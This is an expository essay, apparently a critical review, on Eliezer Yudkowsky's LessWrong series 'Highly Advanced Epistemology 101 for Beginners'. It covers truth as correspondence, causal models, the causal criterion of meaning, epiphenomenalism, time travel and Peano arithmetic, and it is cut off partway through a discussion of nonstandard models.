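# Yudkowsky's "Highly Advanced Epistemology 101 for Beginners": truth, causality, logic and morality

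## The sequence and its account of truth

*Highly Advanced Epistemology 101 for Beginners* is a series of sixteen essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, about what makes a statement true and what makes it meaningful. (Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and belief.) The essays appeared between October 2012 and January 2013 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence that Yudkowsky founded. Yudkowsky's contents page for the series (2018) divides them into four groups: four introductory essays on truth and rationality, five on physics and causality, five on mathematics and logic, and two on "mixed reference", his name for statements that apply something defined by logic to something in the physical world. In the wiki entry *Highly Advanced Epistemology 101 For Beginners*, Miller called the series a "bottom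 up guide" and noted that it followed a gap of three years.

Before that gap, from 2006 to 2009, Yudkowsky had written several hundred blog posts that readers call "the Sequences". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he was a senior researcher, later collected around 340 of them in an ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (2015). The book does not include the later series. Bensinger (2015) listed its twenty-six parts when announcing it on LessWrong, and all the blog posts in them date from the earlier period. Yudkowsky introduced the new essays as groundwork for a further series, "Open Problems in Friendly AI", where "friendly" means having goals that are good for people. He built them around what he calls meditations, puzzles for the reader to try before going on, because people remember an answer better if they have first tried to find it themselves. He answers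 some a few lines later and leaves others for a later essay.

### Map and territory

The first essay, *The Useful Idea of Truth* (2012), opens with quotations from people who distrust the word "truth". One of them, Dale Carrico, grants that a hypothesis can be falsifiable or can fit the evidence, but thinks that calling it "true" only emphasizes how strongly the speaker believes it. Yudkowsky begins his answer with an experiment on small children.

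In the Sally-Anne test, which Yudkowsky credits to a 1985 paper by the psychologists Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, a child watches Sally hide a marble in a covered basket. Sally leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a lidded box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it. Children under about four pick the box, where the marble is, while older children pick the basket, where Sally thinks it is. The younger children have only a model of where the marble is. The older children also have a model of Sally's belief, so they can notice when the two disagree. Yudkowsky uses "map" for the belief and "territory" for the reality it is about.

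Yudkowsky holds that every meaningful belief has a truth-condition, a way reality could be that would make the belief true. The truth-condition of Sally's belief is that the marble is in the basket, so her belief is true if the marble is there and false if Anne has moved it. Someone with a quite different brain can hold a belief with the same truth-condition, and when people call a "sentence" or a "proposition" true or false apart from any believer, they mean this shared condition.

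Yudkowsky then borrows a pattern from the logician Alfred Tarski: "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, "the sky is blue" is true if and only if the sky is blue, and so on. The two halves of each statement are about different things, although the statement can look empty because both halves use the same words. In Sally's case, one half is about a pattern of neurons firing inside a skull, and the other is about a small plastic ball.

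A sceptic can still object that nobody ever compares a belief directly with the world. When Anne judges that Sally is wrong, she compares her idea of what Sally believes with her own idea of where the marble is. Judging one's own beliefs works the same way, which is why a listener normally learns no more from "I believe the sky is blue, and that's true" than from "the sky is blue". Perhaps, then, talk of truth is only a way of claiming special status for one's own opinions.

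Yudkowsky replies that beliefs determine a person's predictions but not the results, which depend only on reality. Someone who firmly believes he can fly may step off a cliff expecting to be safe, but his belief will not slow his fall. Because predictions and results sometimes differ, something other than belief must determine the results, and Yudkowsky calls it reality.

Beliefs and reality are also causally connected. Yudkowsky shows how by tracing the way a person learns that a shoelace has come undone. A photon leaves the sun, and the shoelace absorbs and re-emits it. The re-emitted light passes through the pupil and strikes a molecule in the retina, which changes shape. This sets off changes in the surrounding protein and then in a chain of cells, until one of them crosses a threshold and fires. The impulse travels at 1 to 100 metres per second through a relay in the middle of the brain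 to the visual cortex at the back, where neurons assemble a picture. The temporal lobes recognise an untied lace. The information from the light is now in the same form as the brain's other information, so the brain can compare it with the old belief that the lace was tied and drop that belief.

The last step is still a brain state, and the person can check it only against other brain states. But the shoelace is now among the causes of the belief, and if the lace had been tied, the same process would have led to the opposite belief. This is a decent answer to the charge of privilege, because such a process favours no one's opinion. It will not persuade a sceptic who doubts that shoelaces exist, and Yudkowsky does not address that sceptic.

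In a comment under the essay, Yudkowsky wrote that he had not seen a philosopher go explicitly from the correspondence theory of truth (a belief is true when it matches reality) to the causal processes that produce the match, and from there to the rule that one has to look at things to draw accurate maps of them. Commenters suggested several possible precedents. The closest were reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it, and Fred Dretske's book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, which explains perception as a transfer of information from the world to the head. The ideas were therefore already familiar, and Yudkowsky mostly contributed a plain example.

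### A machine with nobody to argue with

The difference between belief and reality does not by itself show that anyone needs a word for the match between them. Using Tarski's pattern, a speaker can replace "Jane believes the sky is blue, and that's true" with "Jane believes the sky is blue; also, the sky is blue" without losing any meaning.

To see how far the recipe reaches, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that works alone and never has to win an argument. Its designers have taught it to talk about beliefs and about realities, but never about truth. It gives a probability of 98% to its being a cloudless day, and it knows that this number sits in its memory. It also holds that on a cloudless day its sensors have a 99.9% chance of detecting blue through the window. It keeps the two apart, and knows that writing a different number into memory would not change the colour of the sky. Suppose someone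 ships the computer to another continent, where it looks out expecting blue and sees black. It works out that it had stored a high probability of day while outside it was night, and it corrects the entry. Every step goes through without the word "true". (Yudkowsky later added a note for modern readers that this is a machine of the kind people once designed by hand, and not a large language model.)

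The machine could not think in general terms about how to get things right. It could not recognize that an accurate map of any city makes a traveller more likely to reach the airport on time, or that nobody gets an accurate map by sitting in a living room with closed eyes. It also could not reason that, since true beliefs tend to predict better than false ones, putting more trust in hypotheses that predict well should make its whole picture of the world truer over time. These thoughts are about maps and territories in general, so no list of particular cases can replace them. Yudkowsky compares this to sitting. A cat can sit on a chair without any concept of sitting, but someone who wants to design a better chair needs the concept. Similarly, an animal can be surprised and change its mind without a general idea of truth, but a creature needs that idea to deliberately improve how it thinks.

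Yudkowsky's third essay, *Rationality: Appreciating Cognitive Algorithms* (2012), treats the word "rational" the same way, shortening "it's rational to believe the sky is blue" to "the sky is blue". One needs the word only to discuss ways of thinking that generally bring beliefs closer to reality or people closer to their goals, as in "chasing sunk costs is irrational".

Deflationism, the view that Tarski's pattern already contains everything there is to say about truth, poses a challenge to this account. Yudkowsky took himself to be rejecting it, since by his summary deflationists hold that the word "true" can be removed from every sentence, but they need not hold that. A commenter on the first essay pointed to the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who describes deflationists as making the same two points as Yudkowsky, that "X is true" collapses into "X" and that the word is useful for generalising.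 A deflationist can read "true beliefs predict better" as shorthand for an endless list of statements such as "if someone believes that the lace is untied, and it is untied, his predictions will tend to succeed", with one for every sentence there is. No finite mind can write out the list, so the word is indispensable, but it does not follow that it names a real relation between minds and things. The isolated AI example establishes only the need for a general concept of truth, which deflationists can accept, so the case that truth is such a relation has to rest on the shoelace example.

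Tarski's pattern doesn't help in choosing between the two camps, because defenders of most theories of truth say that theirs satisfies it. Another commenter objected that Tarski never meant the pattern as a definition, and the original paper confirms this. In *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, Tarski (1944) calls a definition of truth adequate if every sentence of the form "X is true if, and only if, p" follows from it. He adds that neither the pattern nor any single instance of it is a definition, and that each instance is at most a "partial definition", covering one sentence. He also thought the usual talk of "correspondence to reality" too imprecise to serve as a definition.

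To show why passing is not enough, the commenter imagined a speaker in whose language "snow is white" means that grass is green. For that speaker, too, "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, because grass is green and snow is white. But if grass turned red and snow stayed white, the sentence would be false. The pattern classifies the sentence correctly only by luck, because it doesn't capture what the sentence's truth depends on. Yudkowsky accepted the criticism and changed his text to say that Tarski "described" truth rather than "defined" it.

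Yudkowsky left out a further complication, saying it might distract from the main text. The sentence "this sentence is not true" is true if and only if it is not true, and Tarski concluded that a language that can express such sentences cannot be consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* explains that he therefore defined truth for one language only inside another, stronger one. The solitary AI would face the same problem if it reasoned in a single language about the truth of everything it could state in that language.

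The more damaging gap concerns the word "correspondence". Yudkowsky regarded the correspondence theory as settled because the Stanford Encyclopedia lists it first, which is weak support. One commenter asked what makes a string of words, or a pattern of neurons, correspond to one piece of the world and not another. Tarski did not explain this. He defined the truth of complex sentences in terms of simpler cases, in which an object satisfies a condition such as "x is white", and took the simplest cases for granted. In the decades after Tarski, a number of philosophers, following Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, tried to explain the connection through causes. On this view, "electron" refers to electrons because the right causal chains run from electrons to the people who use the word. The shoelace story fits this approach well, but Yudkowsky presents it as an account of how beliefs become accurate,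 and a belief must already be about the lace before it can be accurate or inaccurate. The story also covers only things that have effects. Light does not bounce off the number four or an obligation, yet people call statements about both of them true. A commenter raised these cases, and the last seven essays of the series deal with them.

### Beliefs that only seem to mean something

If judging truth means comparing one part of a map with another, a person can accept an empty sentence as true without noticing. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a word he made up. A literature professor teaches that the writers Carol, Danny and Elaine are "post-utopians", as one can tell from the "colonial alienation" in their work. The students memorize the label and write "Elaine" when the exam asks them to name a post-utopian writer. A student who writes that Elaine is not a post-utopian loses the mark. Tarski's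 pattern does not reveal that the sentence about Elaine is empty, since it fits that sentence as well as it fits the one about snow.

The term "post-utopian" might mean something. If many professors, each working alone, sorted unfamiliar texts in the same way, they would evidently be detecting some feature of the writing, even if none of them could say what it was. But the professor may have memorized the phrase from an earlier professor, and there may be no one left alive who means anything by it. In that case, "post-utopian" and "colonial alienation" are connected only to each other. Someone who holds the belief gets no warning of this, because an empty belief feels the same from the inside as a meaningful one. People can even quarrel over it, since one side need only shout "yes" and the other "no".

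Many readers disliked the example. Some said that "post-utopian" does raise expectations, for instance that the author believed in utopias when young and later gave them up. Others thought Yudkowsky was mocking a field he did not know, and one asked whether he considered "Impressionist" meaningless too. He replied that he had no idea what Impressionism was, but that if a panel of artists mostly agreed on who was an Impressionist, that would be a good sign that they were reacting to something they could see. He also edited the essay to set the example further apart from the rest. The example has no value as a judgment of literary scholarship, but the argument only requires that such a word could exist. The readers who defended the term did so by connecting it to something outside the circle, which is the test he was proposing.

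Turning that test into a rule is harder. The best-known attempt is verificationism, which holds that a statement has meaning only if its truth would make some difference to what people could observe. Yudkowsky's counterexample is a photon fired into the void between galaxies. Because the universe is expanding, the photon eventually crosses a horizon from beyond which nothing can return, so no later observation can bear on whether it still exists. Yet "it flies on" seems true, and "it blinks out of existence once we can't see it" seems false, partly because that would violate conservation of energy. The question can also matter in practice, since people considering sending a colony ship past the same horizon would want to know whether the ship would still be there. Yudkowsky still thinks that asking what one would expect to see is an excellent way to catch an empty belief, but he doesn't accept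 it as a definition of meaning.

A second attempt defines meaning in terms of the world instead of the observer. Under this rule, a statement has meaning if some arrangement of the universe's atoms would make it true. "I am in Paris" passes, since moving the speaker's atoms to Paris would make it true. Trying to imagine the arrangement is useful because it exposes how poorly people understand sentences such as "suffering builds character", which are much easier to say than to picture. But it fails badly as a rule. No arrangement of atoms makes quantum mechanics true, so the theory would have counted as meaningless before anyone tested it. And when physicists found that the world is fundamentally made of quantum fields, not atoms, every statement that counted as meaningful would have turned out false.

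Each attempt fails because its definition of meaning includes a guess about the world, or about what people can observe of it. Yudkowsky closes the essay by asking readers, as a meditation, to find a rule that excludes empty claims about "post-utopian" authors without ruling out in advance anything that might be true. His first answer, a few essays later, is to replace the failed rule's requirement that statements be about atoms with a requirement that they be about causes and effects.

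## Causal models and which statements about the world have meaning

If meaningful statements are about causes and effects, Yudkowsky needs an exact account of cause and effect. He took one from statistics and computer science, where Judea Pearl, Peter Spirtes, Thomas Verma and others worked out in the 1980s how to infer the direction of cause and effect from survey data, without an experiment. He explains their method in *Causal Diagrams and Causal Models* (2012), which he meant as an introduction with nothing new in it.

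### From a table to a diagram

A burglar or a small earthquake can set off a house alarm. Someone who hears the alarm suspects a burglar, but drops the suspicion after learning that there was an earthquake, because the earthquake already explains the noise. Early AI researchers had trouble expressing this in strict logic, because a rule such as "alarm implies burglar" leaves no way to withdraw the conclusion.

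Probabilities solve that problem. Yudkowsky gives a table with a probability for each of the eight combinations of burglar, earthquake and alarm. The combinations with an alarm add up to 0.02403, and those with both an alarm and a burglar add up to 0.01526, so hearing the alarm makes a burglar about 63% likely. If there was also an earthquake, the probability that there was no burglar is 98%.

Such tables quickly become too large. A table for forty yes-or-no variables has 1,099,511,627,776 entries. A computer could store them, but nobody could collect enough observations to estimate them all.

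A causal model replaces the table with a diagram. Arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop, and the variables with arrows into a given variable are its parents. Each variable needs only its own probabilities given its parents, and the probability of any complete state of affairs is the product of these:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Yudkowsky adds recessions to the example, which make burglary more common. The probability of an earthquake is 0.01 and that of a recession is 0.33. The probability of a burglary is 0.04 in a recession and 0.01 otherwise. The probability of the alarm going off is 0.9 with only a burglar, 0.8 with only an earthquake, 0.95 with both and 0.001 with neither. The chance of a burglar and an alarm with no earthquake and no recession is 0.99 × 0.67 × 0.01 × 0.9, or about 0.6%. The model needs eight numbers, while a full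 table would need fifteen. With a million variables and at most four parents each, the model would need at most 16 million numbers, compared with 2 to the power of a million for the table.

The saving comes from the missing arrows, each of which is a claim that data can refute. In this model a recession affects the alarm only through burglars. If someone already knows whether there is a burglar, learning of a recession should not help them predict the alarm, and if it does, the diagram is wrong.

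### Weight, exercise and Reddit

Yudkowsky applies this to an invented survey of 422,742 people, which records whether they are overweight, whether they exercised at least twice in the past week, and whether they visited Reddit in the past three days. Only 10% of exercisers are overweight, against 28% of everyone else. Exercise might keep weight down, or being overweight might make exercise less enjoyable. The Reddit data help determine which explanation is right, even though Reddit use seems unrelated to the question.

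| Share who use Reddit | Overweight | Not overweight |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 13.8% | 14.1% |
| Exercisers | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Non-exercisers | 15.6% | 15.8% |

Knowing someone's weight barely helps predict their Reddit use in the whole population, but it helps a good deal among people who exercise. If exercise affected both weight and Reddit use, they would instead be correlated in the whole population, because both would depend on how much people exercise, and uncorrelated within each exercise group. A causal chain from weight through exercise to Reddit use, or in the opposite direction, would produce the same pattern, so none of these models fits the data.

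The pattern in the table arises when two variables both affect a third, as a burglar and an earthquake can both set off an alarm. The two are unrelated until the alarm goes off, after which evidence for one is evidence against the other. In the survey, 21% of overweight people who don't use Reddit exercise, compared with 9% of those who do. Among people who aren't overweight, the drop is smaller, from 46% to 38%. Overweight Reddit users are therefore especially scarce among exercisers. A commenter pointed out that another possibility had to be checked, that exercise affects weight and has no connection with Reddit. The figures rule this out too, because 32% of Reddit users exercise, compared with 41% of other people. That leaves a diagram in which weight and Reddit use both affect exercise, and exercise affects neither.

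One of the inference's three assumptions is that there are no causal loops, although weight and exercise could easily influence each other over the years. A modeller can remove the loop by treating this month's weight and next month's as separate variables, but a single survey doesn't record both.

Another assumption, which statisticians call faithfulness, is that no two influences cancel out. A driver who presses the accelerator harder on every hill keeps the car at a steady speed, so the pedal's position shows no correlation with the speed it controls. The notebook page *Graphical Causal Models* calls such cancellation a "conspiracy" among the probabilities that almost any change would break up. This is a reason to expect accidental cancellation to be rare, but it applies less to systems that regulate themselves. A commenter suggested that evolution may have made body weight one of these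 systems.

The last assumption is that no hidden factor affects two of the variables. Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that a gene could cause both weight gain and a dislike of exercise. He considers this less likely because it is more complicated, but he can't rule it out. A commenter illustrates the problem by replacing "overweight" with "wears size 44 trousers or larger". The figures would barely change, and the same reasoning would imply that wearing large trousers stops people from exercising.

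Without this assumption, half of the conclusion survives. Suppose that exercise did lower weight. Reddit users exercise less, whatever the reason, so they would tend to be heavier than other people, and they are not. "Exercise does not affect weight" therefore stands even if there are hidden factors, while "weight affects exercise" does not, because the gene would explain the figures equally well. (As the survey is invented, neither is a finding about real people. Several readers complained that the made-up data happened to support Yudkowsky's own views on dieting.)

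### What the arrows mean

The most serious objection to Yudkowsky's presentation is that the product rule has nothing to do with causes. Any diagram without loops that gives the right probabilities is a "Bayesian network", whatever its arrows stand for. Yudkowsky treats the term as another name for a causal model, a mistake that Ilya Shpitser, a researcher in causal inference, corrected in the comments.

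Davis's *Bayesian Networks Aren't Necessarily Causal* (2023) builds a network from records of rain, a sprinkler, wet pavements and slippery pavements. It uses a standard procedure that adds the variables one at a time and draws arrows only from variables already added to new ones. Starting with rain produces a sensible diagram, but starting with wet pavements produces one in which wet pavements cause rain. Both networks give exactly the same probabilities for everything in the records, including a one-in-four chance of rain.

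The two networks differ only in what they predict would happen if someone interfered, for instance by keeping the pavement dry with a tarpaulin. In the sensible network the chance of rain stays the same, and in the absurd one it falls. Pearl (2009), in *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, defines causation by this difference. Each variable has an equation that gives its value from its causes. Intervening on a variable means deleting its equation and setting its value by hand, and the variable is a cause of whatever changes as a result. A randomised trial does this physically, since a coin toss replaces the patient's own reasons for taking the drug.

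John Wentworth replied to Davis that the records favour the sensible network because it needs only eight numbers, while the absurd one needs nine. Another commenter kept the numbers but renamed the variables, changing "wet" to "camping" and "rain" to "tired", which made the arrows in the nine-number network the plausible ones. Simplicity is therefore some evidence about causes, but it can favour the wrong network.

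In October 2025 a LessWrong user complained more broadly that Yudkowsky moves between treating a causal model as a set of probabilities, as a compact way to store them and as a picture of the world, without saying how these are related. The criticism is fair. The survey argument still works if the arrows stand for causes and the three assumptions hold, but Yudkowsky goes on to make claims about what reality is like, which require the arrows to describe more than a pattern of probabilities.

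### The causal rule for meaning

In *The Fabric of Real Things* (2012), Yudkowsky proposes that a universe is a connected fabric of causes and effects, and that a statement can be true or false of that universe only if it is about things the speaker could find by tracing causal links from himself. He said in a comment that he knew of nobody who had proposed either idea using Pearl's sense of causality.

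The links can run in either direction, so statements about a photon or spaceship that has crossed the cosmic horizon can be meaningful. A speaker can trace his memory of the shipyard back to the shipyard, and then forward to the ship. He has never observed the last stretch of the journey, but he has observed the general law that objects don't vanish. No such path leads to anything called "post-utopian", so the professor's label is meaningless under this rule. A false statement can still be meaningful, such as the claim that the particles at the centre of the Sun briefly formed a chocolate cake on 22 March 2003, which nobody will ever be able to check.

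In *Stuff That Makes Stuff Happen* (2012), Yudkowsky considers the objection that this view is too narrow. The objector says their psychic cousin can name a card before looking at it, and that there is no mechanism for scientists to study: "he just does it." Yudkowsky answers that in a causal model, each variable depends on its parents and some background factors, and the background factors of different variables must be independent. If two of them turn out to be correlated, the diagram is missing an arrow. So if the cousin's guesses match the cards, either the card affects the guess, the guess affects the card, or something else, such as telepathic aliens, affects both. Calling the link spiritual doesn't remove it from the diagram, because a "cause" is just something that makes other things happen.

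The same goes for any accurate belief. A belief that reliably matches the world is correlated with it, so there must be a causal link between them. People can use this to catch their own mistakes. Someone who feels certain that AI will arrive on 4 March 2029 can ask what led him to that date. If nothing connected with the event could have done so, his certainty must have come from something unrelated to it.

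Although the essay is aimed at psychics, its rule excludes less than one might expect. It allows "God spoke to me in my heart", because that statement describes God causing something. But the believer can no longer claim that such events are exempt from ordinary questions about evidence.

### Consciousness without effects

A harder case is epiphenomenalism, the view that the brain causes conscious experience, which has no effect on the brain or anything else physical. In *Causal Reference* (2012), Yudkowsky asks whether his rule makes this view false or meaningless.

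Yudkowsky starts with a programmer who simulates bouncing balls and shadows that follow the balls but never affect them. The programmer knows about the shadows because they appear on his screen. If the balls could think, they could never find out about the shadows, and Yudkowsky argues that they could not even talk about them. To show why, he supposes that our universe is a simulation with two hidden variables, each with two possible values. Whenever he sneezes, one variable switches to its second value and the other to its first. If he then thinks, "What if there's a variable that gets set to 1 when I sneeze?", nothing determines which variable he means or which of its values counts as "1". The word "sun" doesn't have this problem, because it means whatever causes the sensations of brightness and warmth, and following those sensations back leads to the sun.

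Although his sneezes cause the hidden variables to change, he can't reach them by going forwards, as he can the spaceship, because neither he nor anyone else has ever seen a sneeze set a hidden variable. In the spaceship's case, he relies on the law that objects persist, which he has seen at work in many other cases.

Yudkowsky allows one coherent version of epiphenomenalism. A second brain made of shadow particles might sit inside the ordinary one, watching everything and thinking its own thoughts, but it could not move anyone's lips or write a philosophy paper. When a philosopher says aloud, "I have experiences that had no effect on these words", the words come from a brain that those experiences have never affected, so on Yudkowsky's account they are nonsense. If they were also true, that would be an unexplained correlation of the kind that causal models forbid.

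The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) calls a close relative of this argument the most powerful reason for rejecting epiphenomenalism. It also gives a reply by the philosopher William Robinson that exposes a weakness in Yudkowsky's last step. Suppose one brain event causes both a pain and the words "I am in pain". The words then occur only when the pain does, although the pain does not cause them. The brain event is a common cause, which is one of the three explanations Yudkowsky accepts in the case of the psychic cousin. The correlation between the pain and the words therefore has an explanation, and causal models allow it.

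The question of meaning is harder for the epiphenomenalist. Robinson's reply assumes a law that connects brain events with experiences. The philosopher Michael Pauen objects that if experiences have no effects, nobody could have evidence that such a law holds in our world, so the law is in the same position as the hidden sneeze variables. David Chalmers offers one way out. He holds that people are directly acquainted with their experiences and that an experience is part of the belief about it, so the two need no causal link. Yudkowsky's rule excludes that possibility from the start. His argument will persuade people who already think that all knowledge of the world comes through causes, but it gives Chalmers no independent reason to agree.

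### Time travel and whether reality consists of causes

In *Causal Universes* (2012), Yudkowsky uses the Harry Potter novels to illustrate what a world not made of causes and effects would look like. Magic in the novels is causal, since a wizard waves a wand and a rock rises. The exception is the Time-Turner, an hourglass on a necklace that takes its wearer back an hour for each turn and can never change what has already happened.

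Time travel that changes the past would be easy to simulate. A computer would save the state of the world at regular intervals, reload the 8pm state when someone travels back from 9pm, and continue. But if history must be consistent, the state at 9pm depends on the state at 8pm, which depends on who arrives from 9pm. Neither state can be calculated first, so there is no causal diagram of this kind of time travel.

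A world with time travel can still be described exactly. Yudkowsky uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. At each tick, a cell with two living neighbours stays as it is, a cell with three is alive, and any other cell is dead. He takes a 4-by-4 grid that lasts for three ticks and adds one exception: on the second tick, one cell copies its own state from the third. Each tick takes 16 bits to describe, so a whole history takes 48, and there are 2⁴⁸ possible histories, or about 281 trillion. A computer can go through them all and keep the ones that obey the rules. From the same starting position, it can find one valid history in which the time-travelling cell is alive and another in which it is dead. Nothing in that world explains why one would happen and not the other.

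Mathematics contains far more worlds of this kind, which only logic can describe, than worlds that can be worked out step by step from earlier to later. Ours seems to be of the second kind, and Yudkowsky takes this as a hint that perhaps only causal worlds can be real, or can contain conscious beings. He says he doesn't know whether people in a grid with time travel would have real experiences, and he notes that anyone who had insisted on diagrams with separate points would have ruled out modern physics, in which space is continuous. He also rejects the interpretations of quantum mechanics in which measurement makes a system "collapse" into one state, and says his whole argument fails if one of them is right.

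Even the contrast with time travel is less sharp than it looks. A commenter pointed out that the search through all histories is itself a causal process, in which the traveller's arrival depends on every possible future at once. Another replied that this doesn't explain why the search should keep exactly the histories that look like time travel. Still, the first comment shows that "everything has causes" excludes very little, because a diagram with enough arrows fits any observations. The substantive claim is that each event depends directly on only a few others nearby.

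A deeper objection is that causes belong to the map and not to the territory. Yudkowsky introduced causal models because no one could learn a table with a trillion entries, which is a fact about people. A being that knew everything would not need to ask what causes what. Pearl comes close to saying the same when he writes that if a model includes the entire universe, "causality disappears because interventions disappear", as nobody is left outside to intervene. He illustrates this with a drawing by Descartes of a person looking at his own hand. Someone who studies the hand and treats the rest as background would say that the hand's movement changes the path of the light, while someone who studies the brain would say that the light makes the hand move.

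Some commenters defended Yudkowsky by pointing to physics. In the equations that describe how physical systems change, what happens at a point in the next instant depends only on its immediate surroundings. Physics could have lacked this property, since in some equations a change at one place alters the solution everywhere at once. An all-knowing being would also find this local pattern in the world. But the fundamental equations work almost equally well backwards in time, so they do not determine which end of a link is the cause. The commenter who raised this problem admitted having no answer to it.

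So the causal links look real, but their direction may depend partly on the observer. Yudkowsky's rule for meaning can still hold in that case, because it allows links to be followed in either direction. His argument about consciousness is more vulnerable to this problem, because it depends on a difference between having causes and having effects.

Yudkowsky isn't confident enough that the universe is causal to build that assumption into a mind. A reasoner that gives non-causal worlds a probability of exactly zero can never change its mind about them, even if someone hands it a working Time-Turner. He therefore ends by asking how to list every hypothesis that a superintelligent AI should be able to arrive at, including worlds with consistent time loops and stranger worlds still. The list would have to contain worlds that only logic can describe, and tracing causes does not explain how anyone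 can talk about those.

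## Numbers, axioms and second-order logic

A teacher is right to mark "2 + 2 = 5" wrong, but under the causal rule alone, "2 + 2 = 4" would be as meaningless as the label "post-utopian". Numbers have no location and no effects, so nobody can trace a chain of causes from themselves to the fact that 2 + 2 = 4. Yudkowsky therefore proposes a second way for words to refer to something. The speaker states axioms (basic premises) that only one structure satisfies, and the speaker's statements are then true or false of that structure.

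### True and valid

Yudkowsky introduces logic in *Proofs, Implications, and Models* (2012) with an argument about kittens. All kittens are little, and everything little is innocent, so all kittens are innocent. The conclusion may be false of real kittens, but nobody can describe a world in which both premises hold and some kitten is guilty. A guilty kitten would either not be little, which contradicts the first premise, or be little and not innocent, which contradicts the second. Logicians call a world in which the premises hold a model of those premises. A conclusion follows from the premises if it holds in every one of their models. Yudkowsky calls such an inference "valid" and keeps "true" for beliefs that match the physical world. A valid inference from true premises always gives a true conclusion, but validity alone doesn't make the conclusion true.

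He uses this idea to find the mistake in a well-known false proof that starts with two quantities, each equal to 1.

| Line | With x and y equal to 1 | True? |
|---|---|---|
| x = y | 1 = 1 | yes |
| x² = xy | 1 = 1 | yes |
| x² − y² = xy − y² | 0 = 0 | yes |
| (x + y)(x − y) = y(x − y) | 0 = 0 | yes |
| x + y = y | 2 = 1 | no |

The invalid step must be the last one, since it leads from a true line to a false one. It cancels x − y, which is zero. The same step would turn 3 × 0 = 2 × 0 into 3 = 2.

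Nobody can test an inference by going through all the models, some of which contain infinitely many objects. Mathematicians instead derive new sentences using rules, and a reader can check each step by looking at the form of a few earlier sentences. Logicians write X ⊢ Y if the rules lead from premises X to conclusion Y, and X ⊨ Y if Y holds in every model of X. The rules of classical logic are sound, which means that X ⊨ Y whenever X ⊢ Y. Whether the reverse holds depends on the kind of logic.

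"2 + 2 = 4" follows from Giuseppe Peano's axioms of arithmetic, but Yudkowsky thinks that calling it merely valid leaves something out. Two apples and two more made four before anyone had assumed any axioms, and people who study numbers feel that they are discovering facts about them.

### What each axiom removes

*Logical Pinpointing* (2012) is a dialogue with an imaginary logician who has never heard of numbers. The other speaker explains that 0 is a number and that every number has a successor, the number that comes next. The logician pictures two objects, each the successor of the other, so 2 equals 0.

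To prevent this, the speaker adds that 0 is not the successor of any number. The logician then pictures a chain that goes from 0 to 1 to 2 and back to 1. The speaker rules this out by adding that two numbers with the same successor are the same number. In the logician's chain, 0 and 2 both have 1 as their successor, so they would be the same number. That would make 0 the successor of 1, which contradicts the earlier axiom that 0 is not a successor.

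The chain from 0 now has to go on forever, but a second endless chain with its own starting point could also exist. The speaker excludes the second chain by making 0 the only number that isn't a successor. That still permits extra objects that form a closed loop, or a chain that is endless in both directions, like the integers.

Only an axiom about properties removes these. If 0 has a property, and the successor of every number with that property has it too, then all numbers have it:

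∀P: (P(0) ∧ ∀x (P(x) → P(Sx))) → ∀n P(n)

Here S stands for "the successor of". If there were a separate chain, its objects would lack the property of lying on the chain from 0. But 0 has this property and it always passes to the successor, so the axiom requires every number to have it. The axiom also makes one of the earlier ones unnecessary, since 0 has the property "is 0 or a successor" and it too always passes to the successor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2019) accordingly leaves out the requirement that 0 be the only number that isn't a successor.

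This last axiom, called induction, needs second-order logic. First-order logic can generalise only over objects, as in "every number has a successor". Second-order logic can also generalise over properties. A property here is any way of sorting the objects into two groups, even one that nobody can describe.

Any two structures that satisfy these axioms have the same form. We can show this by pairing the zero of one with the zero of the other, then successors with successors. No object gets two partners, because the chains never loop or merge. Every object gets a partner, because having one is a property that zero has and that passes from each object to its successor.

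Addition brings in nothing new. It takes two rules, x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y), and since 2 is SS0, they give

SS0 + SS0 = S(SS0 + S0) = SS(SS0 + 0) = SSSS0, which is 4.

Yudkowsky concludes that axioms are how a speaker manages to talk about numbers rather than something else, not guesses about objects that people can already pick out in some other way. He gives the analogy of a dispute over whether unicorns must be attracted to virgins. There are no unicorns to check, so people who disagree have only started from different premises and are talking about different things.

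### Apples and clouds

Apples in a bowl satisfy the number axioms as long as none appears or vanishes on its own. Anything that follows from the axioms is therefore true of the apples, whatever the person counting them believes. Clouds don't behave like numbers, because two clouds that collide form one bigger cloud, and assuming otherwise would not change that. A prediction about the apples is not certain, since somebody might steal one, but then the error would be in a premise, not in the arithmetic.

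One could reason about the apples directly, but a proof about numbers applies to everything that behaves like numbers, including calculators. Yudkowsky adds that people learn about numbers only by observing physical things that behave like them, including their own brains. This explains how a brain can know about numbers, which have no effect on it. But nobody can check that a calculator would follow the axioms forever, so the observer has to generalise from a finite number of sums.

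The dialogue ends by asking why 2 + 2 comes out the same each time, a question Yudkowsky admits he can't phrase sensibly. One reader answered that the axioms make no reference to time, so nothing in them could change. Another asked about a sum that comes to 4 the first trillion times and then to 5. A third said that such a calculation would not match numbers, then noticed that this was circular and gave up.

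### Numbers that first-order axioms can't exclude

In two later dialogues, Yudkowsky shows that no first-order axioms can single out the natural numbers. First-order arithmetic replaces the induction axiom with an infinite list of axioms, one for each formula that describes some numbers. One such formula is "x is not equal to x + 3". It is true of 0, because 0 isn't a successor. If it is true of x, it is also true of the successor of x, because numbers with equal successors are equal. By induction it is true of every number, which rules out a separate loop of three objects. Similar formulas rule out loops of every other length, but no formula describes exactly the numbers on the chain from 0, so the endless separate chains remain possible.

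A cleverer choice of first-order axioms would not help. Any first-order axioms that are true of the ordinary numbers can be extended with a new name, c, and an endless series of further axioms: c is greater than 0, c is greater than 1, c is greater than 2, and so on. By the compactness theorem, a collection of first-order sentences has a model if every finite selection from it has one. The ordinary numbers are a model of every finite selection from this collection, because c can always be a large enough ordinary number. If the largest number c must exceed is 2²⁵⁶, for example, c can be 2²⁵⁶ + 1. The whole collection therefore has a model, which satisfies the original axioms but contains an object larger than every ordinary number.

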